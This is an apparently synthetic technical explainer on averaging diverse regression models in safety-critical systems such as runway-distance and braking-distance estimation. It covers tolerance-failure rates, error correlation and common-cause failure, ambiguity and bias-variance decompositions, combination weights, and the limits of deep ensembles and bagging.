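# Ensembles of diverse models for safety-critical regression, and the common failures that diversity does not remove

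## Learned estimators in safety-critical systems and what counts as a failure

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models, called members, that all estimate the same quantity, together with a rule for combining their estimates into one, often a plain average. The combined estimate is usually better than a typical member's because the members make somewhat different errors. Designers of safety-critical systems, whose malfunction can hurt people or destroy property, want the stronger property that members are almost never dangerously wrong on the same input. Judging whether this is possible requires first defining when an estimate is dangerously wrong, and then understanding why learned models go wrong.

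### Learning to predict a number

Regression predicts a number, such as a distance, a load or a temperature, unlike classification, which predicts a category, such as "pedestrian". A regression model learns from training data, which consists of many inputs, each paired with the right answer or a measurement of it. The aim is to approximate a function too complicated to program directly, using inputs paired with slightly noisy values of that function, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the avionics company Daedalean.

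The model itself is a formula with adjustable parameters, millions of them in a large neural network. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, which is a score of how wrong the model is on the training data. For regression the usual loss is the mean squared error. If the model predicts ŷᵢ where the true value is yᵢ, and there are n examples, then

MSE = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

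The square root of this, the root mean squared error (RMSE), has the same units as the prediction and indicates the typical size of an error. Because errors are squared, one error of 10 m counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 m. An error of +10 m also counts as much as one of −10 m, so training moves predictions towards the mean of the plausible answers, not towards the safe side.

Some of the clearest uses are in aviation. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to locate the four corners of a runway in an image from an approaching aircraft. A separate calculation uses those corners and the runway's known dimensions to find the aircraft's position and orientation. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*,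 describes an Airbus project that uses a small network in place of physics models that authorities have validated, because those models need too much memory and computing time to run on board. Maintenance engineers also use regression, for instance to estimate the remaining life of an engine bearing from its sensor history.

A low loss on the training data shows only that the model fits those examples, so developers also test it on held-out data of the same kind, where errors are usually somewhat larger. Distribution shift is a worse problem. It occurs when the inputs in use differ in kind from those in training, as when a model trained only on images of dry runways is given an image of a snow-covered one. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), nobody should trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data,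 and coverage is hard even to define for cameras, lidar and radar because every input is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Cima and colleagues hold that any performance guarantee on new data first requires a check that inputs match the distribution identified during development.

### When an error becomes a failure

A regression model's predictions are nearly always slightly wrong, so counting wrong answers is not useful as it is for classification. A prediction is instead called a tolerance failure when its error is larger than the surrounding system can safely tolerate.

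Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, turns this into a measurement called the Exceedance Rate. For a data set D with errors Eᵢ and a safety threshold τ,

ExR(τ) = (number of examples in D with |Eᵢ| > τ) / (number of examples in D)

The threshold must not exceed the operational tolerance. Dalla Corte takes this tolerance from a regulation or an equivalent conventional instrument where one already fixes it. Otherwise, one can derive it from the system. If the safety-relevant variable may change by at most Δ, and the system amplifies a model error by up to a factor of k, the tolerance can be at most Δ/k. Because Δ and k depend on the system, the same model can be acceptable in one aircraft and not in another.

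The Exceedance Rate estimates the probability of failure only if the test data represent real operation, the recorded "true" values are accurate, and the relation between input and answer does not drift over time. The first condition is probably the hardest to meet, because test data contain few examples of the rare situations that matter most.

Average error is a poor measure of how often a model fails, because models with the same average error can have very different failure rates. Suppose three models estimate a distance, each with an RMSE of 10 m, in a system that tolerates errors of up to 30 m. The first is always off by exactly 10 m and never fails. The second has normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and fails on 0.27% of inputs. The third is exact on 99% of inputs and off by 100 m on the other 1%, where it fails. An RMSE of 10 m is compatible with a failure rate as high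 as about 11% (10² divided by 30² is one ninth).

The runway networks show the same gap in practice. Across the networks in Valentin and colleagues' proposed design, the mean error in locating a runway corner ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on a validation set of 1,261 images. But they also show an example in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 m closer than it is, and they describe this kind of error as a common failure mode.

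A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in some conditions. Dalla Corte gives a made-up but plausible table for a vision model, with test images grouped by light and visibility. The Exceedance Rate is 0.3% on 3,333 daytime images with visibility above 5 km, and 4.8% on 96 night images with visibility under 1 km. The rate across all 7,284 images in the table is 0.8%, which matches neither group. Dalla Corte therefore proposes a separate limit for the worst groups, and would require the developer to retrain a model that cannot meet it or forbid the model's use in those conditions.

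### When only one direction is dangerous

Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but in many uses only one of them is hazardous. For example, an aircraft can run off the end of the runway if its braking distance is underestimated, while an overestimate may send it to a longer runway, which takes more time and fuel.

Airbus figures reported by Ducoffe show that a safer model can have a much larger mean squared error. The team trained a network on 544,000 samples from the reference braking model and tested it on 181,000 more. With squared error as the loss, the mean squared error was 5.3, and the network underestimated the braking distance in 55% of tests. This is roughly what one should expect, because squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. The team then added a constant to every prediction, just large enough to remove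 all underestimates in a separate calibration set, and changed the loss so that training took this shift into account. Underestimates fell to at most 1 in 100,000 tests, while the mean squared error rose about 18-fold, to 94.

*A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Sébastien Gerchinovitz and Jayant Sen Gupta, 2020) gives the theory behind the shift and defines safety as overestimating the reference model with high probability. For the braking network, the team could guarantee a probability of underestimation of at most 4 in 10,000, about forty times looser than the test result. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set.

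In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) sought a proof that the network never underestimates. They could give one only for functions that never decrease as their inputs increase. On an aircraft simulation with six inputs, an ordinary network had an RMSE of 3.3 and overestimated on 65.1% of test points, leaving about a third with underestimates, the dangerous kind of error. The provably safe network had an RMSE of 309.3. A network trained on targets raised by 300, without a guarantee, also overestimated on every test point and had an RMSE of 302.6, so most of the increase in error comes from overestimating everywhere and has little to do with the proof.

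Whether an overestimate or an underestimate is dangerous depends on the quantity being estimated. For the remaining life of a bearing and the distance to an obstacle, overestimates are dangerous. In *Spacecraft Safe Robust Control Using Implicit Neural Representation for Geometrically Complex Targets* (2025), for example, a learned model estimates a spacecraft's distance from the surface of the object it is approaching. An overestimate risks a collision, while an underestimate only makes the controller cautious. For distance to a runway, errors in either direction can matter, since an aircraft may descend too early or too late.

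### Failure-rate targets and redundancy

Safety engineers start from the harms a system could cause and estimate how severe and how probable each one is. They aim to reduce the resulting risk below a level that society will tolerate. Designers then allocate shares of the risk to subsystems and components, as the National Academies describe. Civil aviation sets numerical limits. The table compares the European limits for hardware in large helicopters with those Dalla Corte proposes for a learned regression model. The proposed limits do not yet include a deduction for the likelihood that the model does worse in service than in tests.

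| Worst effect of the failure | Hardware limit, per flight hour | Proposed limit on a model's Exceedance Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 10% |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 5% |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3% |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1% |

The gap is larger than it looks because the two columns have different units. A camera system making 30 estimates a second makes 108,000 an hour, so a 1% failure rate means about a thousand tolerance failures an hour. These would come in runs, since consecutive images resemble each other. Dalla Corte treats these percentages as partial safety targets and expects monitors, fallback functions and human oversight to supply the rest. The National Academies make a similar comparison for classification, where an error rate of 5% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, counts as excellent, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee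 considers that gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

Engineers normally use redundancy to reach reliability targets that no single component can meet. Suppose each of two components fails 1 time in 10,000, and the system fails only when both do. If the failures are independent, the system fails 1 time in 100 million. This is attractive for learned models because testing can nearly demonstrate the first rate but is very unlikely to demonstrate the second. The Airbus team needed 181,000 calibration samples to guarantee a rate of 4 in 10,000. Demonstrating 1 in 100 million directly, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

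But the multiplication rests on an assumption. The exact rule is

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

and the last term equals B's ordinary failure rate only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of A on some input leaves the probability of B failing there unchanged. If B fails on just one in ten of the inputs where A fails, the pair fails 1 time in 100,000, a thousand times more often than the multiplication promised. If B fails whenever A does, the second component adds nothing.

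A joint failure occurs when two or more components fail on the same input, and it is a common-cause failure when a single shared cause produces it. A well-known case is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. The rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, both running software written for the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a faster trajectory, and a value related to its horizontal velocity grew too large for the 16-bit number the software used to store it. The standby unit shut down, the active unit followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The spare unit was good protection against a broken circuit but not against an input that the shared software could not handle.

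A similar problem arises in learned systems. Valentin and colleagues check the four predicted runway corners against each other by computing the aircraft position that fits them best and measuring the remaining mismatch. The 184 m error stands out because no possible aircraft position fits all four corners. They note, however, that the check weakens as the errors at the corners become correlated. With perfect correlation it cannot work, since the corners can all be wrong and still form a consistent picture of a runway. The corners are outputs of one network, not of four separate models, but any safeguard that relies on comparing answers has the same weakness.

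### Three models and a runway

For example, suppose three models each estimate an aircraft's distance to a runway. Each model is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 m. The system tolerates an error of up to 30 m in either direction, which is three standard deviations. A normally distributed error exceeds that limit about 0.27% of the time, so each model has a tolerance failure on about 1 in 370 inputs.

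The failure rate is sensitive to the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution. Valentin and colleagues defend this assumption for their runway corners by arguing that many small independent sources of error, such as camera noise and lighting, tend to add up to a normal distribution. Their measured errors fitted it well, although they suggest widening the predicted standard deviations by about 20% before relying on them for safety. In the example, if the standard deviation were 12 m when the designer believed it was 10 m, the failure rate would rise from 0.27% to 1.2%. An error of 184 m would be 18 standard deviations out, which is almost impossible under a normal distribution, so the example covers ordinary errors but not those that occur when a network mistakes one feature of the scene for another.

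If the three models fail independently, all three fail on the same input about 2 times in 100 million, and at least two do so about once in 46,000 inputs. If they always make the same error, all three fail together once in 370 inputs. Testing each model on its own would give identical results in both cases. Averaging the three estimates can also reduce their ordinary errors, but the size of the reduction again depends on whether those errors differ.

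## How much averaging several models reduces error

Suppose three models estimate the distance to a runway as 1,003, 1,009 and 994 m, and the true distance is 1,000 m. Their errors are +3, +9 and −6 m. The average estimate is 1,002 m, which is closer than any of the three because the errors have different signs and partly cancel. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) gives an exact formula for how much this cancellation reduces squared error. The paper is about neural networks, but the formula holds for any kind of model.

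### The ambiguity decomposition

Let y be the true value, fᵢ the prediction of member i, M the number of members and f̄ their plain average. Each member's error is its distance from the average plus the error of the average itself:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y)

The next step is to average this over all the members. The last term then disappears, because the members' signed distances from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging leaves

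(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error therefore equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the ensemble mean. Krogh and Vedelsby call the subtracted term the ambiguity, and it is exactly what diversity means under squared loss. In the example, the members' squared errors are 9, 81 and 36, which average 42. The members lie 1, 7 and 8 m from the ensemble mean, so the diversity is (1 + 49 + 64)/3 = 38. The difference is 4, the square of the ensemble's 2 m error.

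The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions, so it is never larger than that mean and is smaller whenever the members disagree. The average can still be less accurate than the best member. If three members had errors of +1, +9 and +11 m, the average would be off by 7 m, while the best member would be off by only 1 m. This hardly matters on a single input, since nobody knows in advance which member is closest. It matters more if one member is the most accurate on nearly every input, because using that member alone might then be better.

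A system can compute the diversity term in operation because the calculation doesn't require the true value. The members' average squared error on an input is always at least as large as their diversity there. For example, estimates of 940, 1,000 and 1,060 m have a diversity of 2,400 m², so at least one of them is wrong by about 49 m (the square root of 2,400) or more, whatever the true distance to the runway. But Krogh and Vedelsby note that low diversity does not imply low error. If three models all estimate 1,000 m and the runway is 800 m away, their diversity is zero and each is wrong by 200 m.

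### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition applies to models that already exist. Predicting how much a planned ensemble would gain requires knowing something about where the errors come from. Repeating the training produces a somewhat different model each time, because training has random elements such as the choice of examples collected and the starting values of the parameters. On a given input, the bias is the average error over many repetitions, and the variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. A single model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, plus any noise in the recorded answers.

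Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, extended this to the average of several models. Their result includes a third quantity, the covariance, which is positive when two members tend to deviate in the same direction. In the form that Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, give for data without noise,

expected squared error = (average bias)² + (1/M) × (average variance) + (1 − 1/M) × (average covariance)

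Adding members shrinks the variance term, to a tenth of its single-model value with ten members, while the factor on the covariance term grows towards 1. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* reaches the same result for least-squares models and adds that the covariance term vanishes if the members are trained on independent data sets. Brown and colleagues point out that Harry Markowitz published an equivalent formula in 1952 in his work on investment portfolios, where buying more shares reduces risk only to the extent that the shares do not rise and fall together.

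The bias term does not depend on the number of members. Averaging cancels biases of opposite sign, as when one member tends to be 5 m too high and another 5 m too low, but a bias that every member shares remains in full. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) show in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that if all members come from one family, such as neural networks of a single design that differ only through randomness in training, the ensemble has the same bias as its members. If they come from families with different biases, the ensemble's bias is lower than the members' average bias.

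Wood and colleagues tested averaging on California house prices using regression trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A single tree of limited depth had a mean squared error of 0.47. An average of 30 trees of unlimited depth, each trained on a random resample of the data, had an error of 0.30. As they added trees, the average bias and average variance stayed constant while diversity grew, until it cancelled nearly all the variance. Large ensembles still had an error of about 0.28, which more trees of the same kind would not reduce because almost all of it was bias (their estimate of bias includes any noise in the recorded prices).

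### The floor set by error correlation

A simple case shows how quickly the benefit of extra members runs out. Suppose that M members are unbiased overall, that each has errors with variance σ², and that every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of M variances, each equal to σ², and M(M − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

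[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

If the errors of M models each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of the models' average has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M. If ρ = 0, this is σ²/M, which a designer can make as small as desired by adding models. If ρ = 1, it is σ² regardless of M. For values in between, adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ².

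When ρ is positive, each member's error can be treated as the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the private parts. Bias can contribute to the shared part because ρ is measured across many inputs, while Ueda and Nakano's covariance is measured over repeated training runs at one fixed input. Suppose every network of some design overestimates distance in rain and underestimates it in bright sun. On any one input this is a bias, but across inputs it makes the networks' errors rise and fall together. Their errors can therefore be highly correlated even if the networks started from unrelated random values and were trained independently.

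Averaging M members whose errors have correlation ρ gives the same variance as averaging M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent members, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.6, three members are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, ten are equivalent to about 1.6, and the limit is about 1.7. Reducing the correlation lowers the variance more than adding members does. With σ = 10 m, the average of three members has a variance of 53 m² at ρ = 0.3, whereas at ρ = 0.6 the variance stays above 60 m² however many members the designer adds.

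### Failure rates in the runway example

In the runway example, a single model whose error has a standard deviation of 10 m exceeds the 30 m limit on about 27 inputs in 10,000. Averaging the three models reduces the standard deviation to 5.8 m if ρ = 0. The limit is then 5.2 standard deviations away, and the average exceeds it on about 2 inputs in 10 million.

If ρ = 0.6, the standard deviation is 8.6 m and the average fails on about 4.6 inputs in 10,000. This is about a sixth of the rate for a single model, but over 2,000 times the rate if the errors were independent. Even the average of infinitely many models with the same correlation would have a standard deviation of 7.7 m and fail on about 1 input in 10,000. The table gives the approximate number of failures of the average per million inputs for several correlations.

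| Error correlation ρ | Standard deviation, 3 members | Failures, 3 members | Failures, 10 members | Failures, infinitely many members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 m | 0.2 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.3 m | 40 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 8.6 m | 460 | 180 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 m | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 10 m | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |

These are failures of the average, not cases where all three members fail together. The average can exceed the limit even when some members are within it, as with errors of 45, 40 and 10 m. If the errors are independent, the average fails about ten times as often as all three members fail together.

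If all three models share a bias, overestimating by 10 m on every input, but are otherwise independent, their average fails on about 2.7 inputs in 10,000, over a thousand times more often than without the bias. If the shared bias is larger than the tolerance, averaging makes failure more likely. Suppose that in some weather condition every model overestimates by 35 m, with the usual 10 m scatter. One model alone fails on 69% of inputs in that condition, because the scatter sometimes brings its estimate within the tolerance. The average of three has less scatter, so it fails on 81%.

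All of these figures assume that the members' errors are jointly normal, so that the average's error is normal too. Without that assumption, averaging can reduce the RMSE but make failures more frequent. The earlier model, for example, is off by 100 m on 1% of inputs and otherwise exact. If its large errors are equally often too high and too low, averaging three such models with independent errors reduces the RMSE from 10 m to 5.8 m, as the formula predicts. But when one of them is off by 100 m, the average is off by 33 m, which is over the limit. The average then fails on about 3% of inputs, three times as often as one model alone. With a fourth member, a single such error would shift the average by only 25 m, which is within the limit, and the failure rate would fall to about 3 in 10,000.

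The average of several models is guaranteed to have a squared error no worse than its typical member's, but it can still exceed the tolerance more often. A single value of ρ is also a poor guide to whether members make their largest errors together, because it is calculated mostly from inputs with ordinary errors.

### Choosing the weights

A designer who knows that one member is more accurate than another might give it more weight. Economists have studied this for decades in order to combine forecasts. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger proposed choosing the weights, which must add up to one, so as to minimize the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased members with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best weight on member 1 is

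w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and member 2 receives the rest. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of this literature, gives the general rule

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where Σ is here the matrix of the variances and covariances of all members' errors, and **1** (written 1 in the formula) is a column of ones.

Suppose the standard deviations are 10 m and 15 m. If the errors are uncorrelated, the rule gives the better member a weight of 0.69, and the combination has a standard deviation of 8.3 m, compared with 9.0 m for equal weights. If ρ = 0.6, equal weights give 11.2 m, which is worse than using the better member alone. The best weights, 0.93 and 0.07, give 9.97 m, so including the worse member barely reduces the error. Once ρ exceeds two thirds, the worse member's best weight is negative and the combined estimate lies outside the range of the two predictions.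 That may be hard to defend in a safety case, because it relies entirely on the correlation staying as estimated. Krogh and Vedelsby do not allow negative weights, and they observe that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero.

If the variances and covariances are known, the optimal combination never has a larger error variance than the best member, a guarantee that a plain average lacks. In practice the developer has to estimate these numbers, of which there are 6 for three members and 210 for twenty. According to *Forecast combinations*, members with similar training and overlapping information tend to have highly correlated errors, which can make the weights unstable. Bates and Granger themselves suggested ignoring the covariances and weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its past mean squared error. Later comparisons across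 many economic series found that this usually did better than trying to account for correlation.

A plain average often does better still, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes an explanation that Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis offered in 2009. When the best weights are close to equal, finding them improves the forecast only slightly, and the error in estimating them can outweigh that gain. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work showing that estimated weights are often further from the true optimum than equal weights are. It also cites evidence that weights fitted to past data can do worse than a plain average after conditions change. The differences may be too small to matter much in either direction. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard tests of forecast accuracy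 generally cannot distinguish combinations with estimated weights from simpler ones.

This evidence may not fully apply to learned models in an aircraft, because economists often have only a few dozen observations. Estimating the weights of M models by least squares from n independent examples raises the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly (M − 1)/n. That is more than 20% for ten forecasts and 40 quarters of data, but only 0.2% for three networks and 1,000 test images, so estimation error is probably a minor concern for a developer with plenty of varied data. The developer should not reuse the training data to estimate the weights, however, since Sollich and Krogh warn that choosing weights to minimize the ensemble's training error can easily lead to overfitting, a close fit to those examples that does not carry over to new ones.

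A more serious problem is that weights chosen during development may favor a member that does badly under distribution shift. If that member has a weight of 0.93, the others can do little to offset its errors. The weights also need to minimize the right loss. *Forecast combinations* reports a 2004 result by Graham Elliott and Allan Timmermann that the best weights depend strongly on how asymmetric the loss is and how skewed the errors are. Underestimates of braking distance are the dangerous errors, so the weights that minimize squared error are unlikely to be the safest ones.

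### Why more diversity is not always better

Maximizing diversity does not necessarily minimize an ensemble's error. The ambiguity decomposition subtracts diversity from the members' average error, but a change that raises diversity usually raises the members' errors as well. For example, adding 50 m to one member's predictions and subtracting 50 m from another's leaves the ensemble's average prediction unchanged. Diversity may rise a great deal, but the members' average squared error rises by exactly the same amount, so the ensemble is no more accurate and the two members are much less useful on their own. Brown and colleagues show algebraically that this difficulty is general, because the members' average error and their diversity share a component. Designers therefore cannot maximize diversity without affecting the rest of the error.

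Krogh and Vedelsby encountered the same trade-off when they trained five networks on 200 examples to approximate a square wave, which jumps back and forth between two values. They expected that withholding different examples from each network would increase the networks' disagreement by more than it increased their individual errors. With 40 examples withheld from each, the ensemble's error was about the same as with none withheld. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes reduced the error and sometimes increased it.

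Wood and colleagues put this trade-off in a more general form. Leaving out noise, they show that

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

where "bias" under squared loss means the squared bias discussed above. In an ensemble from a single model family, diversity cannot exceed the average variance. The most it can do is cancel the variance, as it nearly did for the house prices, and it never reduces the bias.

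The same equation holds for many losses besides squared error, if the designer combines the predictions in a way that matches the loss. The matching combination is the ordinary average for squared loss and the geometric mean for Poisson loss, which is common for counts. Under Poisson loss, predictions of 4 and 9 therefore combine to 6 instead of 6.5. The formula for diversity also depends on the loss, so the same ensemble can have different amounts of diversity under different losses.

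In some of Wood and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of networks classified handwritten digits. Ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units each were more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100, but the larger networks made the better ensemble because their lower bias and variance outweighed the loss of diversity. When Wood and colleagues varied only the number of networks, diversity correlated almost perfectly with the ensemble's advantage over its average member, with a squared correlation above 0.99. When they varied the depth of ten decision trees, the squared correlation was only about 0.59. A higher diversity score is therefore weak evidence that one ensemble is better than another if their members also differ in quality.

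Training methods that reward members for disagreeing have a similar limitation. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, show that for one such method diversity acts as a kind of inverse regularization. Regularization keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and encouraging diversity weakens this effect. This would help an ensemble that is too rigid for its task but harm one that already fits the noise in its data.

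The equation does not hold for losses that count only whether an answer is right or wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that in classification, the effect of diversity on the error rate necessarily depends on the true answer, so it cannot be calculated from disagreement alone. They also prove that the effect can be harmful. Their proof does not cover regression, but tolerance failures are also counted only as pass or fail. The three models with rare 100 m errors agree on 97% of inputs, and their average fails on almost all of the other 3%.

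## Ways of making models differ and what each achieves

Averaging can remove only the errors that the models do not share. A method of making models differ is therefore useful if it makes their errors less alike without making each model much less accurate. The mildest method is to train one design several times on the same data with different random seeds. Stronger methods change the training examples, the design or the inputs, and some change the loss so that training directly rewards differences between the models.

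### Random starting weights

A deep ensemble consists of networks that share one design and the same training data but start from different random parameter values (weights). Training usually also takes the data in small random batches, which adds to the differences. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell made the method popular in 2017. The method needs no change to the training program, and a developer can train the members in parallel.

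*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) mentions two explanations for why deep ensembles work. One is that different starting points lead to distinct solutions that all fit the data. The other is that several networks together behave like one larger network. If the second explanation is right, a deep ensemble gives little protection against errors that the larger network would also make.

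### Comparing an ensemble with one larger model

The second explanation has a theoretical basis in Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study random-feature regressors, which are simplified neural networks in which training changes only the last layer. The prediction for an input x is

h(x) = (1/√D) Σ φ(ωᵢ, x) θᵢ

where the sum runs over D features. Each ωᵢ is drawn at random and then stays fixed, φ is a simple function such as max(0, ωᵢ·x), called a ReLU, and training chooses only the θᵢ. D is the model's width.

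The main result is about overparameterized models, meaning here that D is larger than the number of training examples, N. Such a model can fit every training example exactly in infinitely many ways. Dern and colleagues use the solution with the smallest sum of squared θᵢ, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero. All members train on the same data and differ only in their random features, much as the members of a deep ensemble differ only in the randomness of training.

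As D grows, the randomness averages out and a single model approaches a fixed function,

h∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y is the column of training answers. For every pair of training inputs, K holds the product of a feature's values at those two inputs, averaged over random draws. k(x) holds the same averages between x and each training input. Dern and colleagues state that the average of infinitely many finite-width members, each with D > N, equals h∞ at every input. Adding members would then have the same effect as widening one model. When D < N, the ensemble instead resembles a model with regularization.

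The proof splits each feature's value at a new input into a part that is a linear function of the feature's values at the training inputs and a remainder that is uncorrelated with those values. The linear part gives h∞ exactly, while the remainder makes individual members deviate from it. The proof then argues that these deviations average to zero. It assumes that K is invertible, that the products of the remainder and the training values are not heavy-tailed, and that the features can fit any set of training answers once D reaches N. Earlier work assumed Gaussian features, which make the remainder independent of the training values. Independence is unrealistic for ReLU features, because a ReLU feature's values at enough training inputs determine its value everywhere.

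However, the weaker assumptions do not seem sufficient for exact equality between an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model. Suppose there is one training input, with the answer 1, and one new input. Each random feature is equally likely to be of two kinds. The first kind has the value 1 at the training input and 2 at the new input, and the second has the values 2 and −1. The product of the two values averages zero, so the infinitely wide model predicts 0 at the new input. A member with two features predicts 2 if both are of the first kind, −0.5 if both are of the second kind and 0 if it has one of each, so an infinite ensemble of such members predicts 0.375. This example meets all the stated assumptions. The gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of features, to about 0.002 at 200 features, and it is zero for Gaussian features. The practical conclusion therefore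 still holds for wide models, although the theorem is probably too strong as stated.

Real ensembles are finite, so it is useful to compare M members with D features each to one model with all MD features. With Gaussian features, the variance due to the random choice of features is proportional to 1/(M(D − N − 1)) for the ensemble and to 1/(MD − N − 1) for the single model, where N is the number of training examples. With four members, 200 features each and 12 training examples, this variance is about 5% higher for the ensemble. For non-Gaussian features, Dern and colleagues bound the difference between the two predictors, but one term of the bound does not shrink as D grows, so the bound alone does not prove that they converge. They also show that, with a small regularization strength λ, the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model differ by at most a constant times λ.

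### The California housing experiments

Dern and colleagues tested the theory on California house prices, using random-feature models, 12 training examples and ensembles of 10,000 members. The ensemble's predictions differed substantially from those of the very wide model when D was below 12, but only slightly when D was above 12. They used a smooth approximation to the ReLU because true ReLU features can violate the assumption that the models can fit any answers, and caused numerical instability. Ensembles and single models with the same total number of features had nearly the same test error.

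They then trained ordinary three-layer neural networks on 12,000 examples. These networks have more parameters than training examples once their layers are about 80 units wide. The difference between ensembles and one large network again shrank as the members grew past this width, although less sharply. Ensembles of networks 256 units wide had roughly the same test error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. As the members became wider, the ensemble's errors also became more correlated with those of one large network.

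Two large ensembles trained from different starting values made more similar errors than two large single networks did, whereas the theory predicts about the same similarity. Dern and colleagues suggest that large single networks are less stable to train, but they did not investigate this. The theory also leaves out an important property of neural networks, that training changes the features themselves and not just the last layer. The experiments make it plausible that the theoretical result carries over approximately, but they cover one small data set with eight input variables and provide little evidence about a network that locates runways in images.

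### What the spread among members measures

If the members average to h∞, the variance of their predictions at an input is the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model. In other words, it measures how much the prediction would change if the model were wider. People often interpret this spread as uncertainty due to a lack of training data. Dern and colleagues show that this interpretation is justified for Gaussian features, where the variance is

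(a term for how poorly the training data determine the answer at x) × (a constant) / (D − N − 1)

The first term is the variance at x under a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of uncertainty about an unknown function. This relation fails for general features. In experiments with ReLU features, the spread and the Gaussian process variance had clearly different shapes across the input range.

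Even in the Gaussian case, the size of the spread depends on the width. With 12 training examples, increasing the width D from 200 to 400 halves the variance at every input without any new data. A fixed alarm threshold on ensemble spread would therefore mean something different at each width.

The result also explains why the members' errors are correlated. All members share the error of h∞, and each adds its own deviation from h∞. In the runway example with ρ = 0.6, the shared part has a variance of 60 m² and the individual part 40 m². If doubling the width halves the individual part, each member's error variance falls from 100 m² to 80 m², but ρ rises to 0.75 and averaging still cannot reduce the variance below 60 m².

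### Resampled training data

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each member on a different random sample of the training data. If the data set has n examples, each sample consists of n draws with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. On average, a sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples.

Bagging works well for decision trees because changing a few training examples can alter a tree's early splits and hence everything below them. Random forests add a second source of difference by limiting each tree to some of the input variables. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) reports that random forests usually do better than bagged trees, which do better than single trees.

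Bagging usually doesn't improve deep ensembles. Abe and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which bagging and similar methods harmed ensembles of deep networks more often than not. A likely reason is that random starting weights already make the networks differ, so resampling mostly just removes over a third of the distinct examples from each network's training set. Breiman noted that bagging helps models whose predictions change a lot between training sets but does little for stable ones.

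Rare conditions pose a further safety problem for bagging. If the data set contains a single image of a snow-covered runway, each resample has about a 37% chance of omitting it, and all three resamples in a three-member ensemble omit it about 5% of the time. If the data set contains no such image, no resample will contain one either. Bagging can therefore make members differ in how they handle what is in the data, but it cannot add missing conditions. Even separate training sets can all lack the same condition.

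### Different architectures

An architecture is the design of a network, such as the number and type of its layers. Members with different architectures may have different biases that partly cancel. Wood and colleagues showed that members from a single family keep the family's bias in full. A developer can also choose architectures that are about equally accurate, so this kind of diversity can involve little loss of accuracy in individual members.

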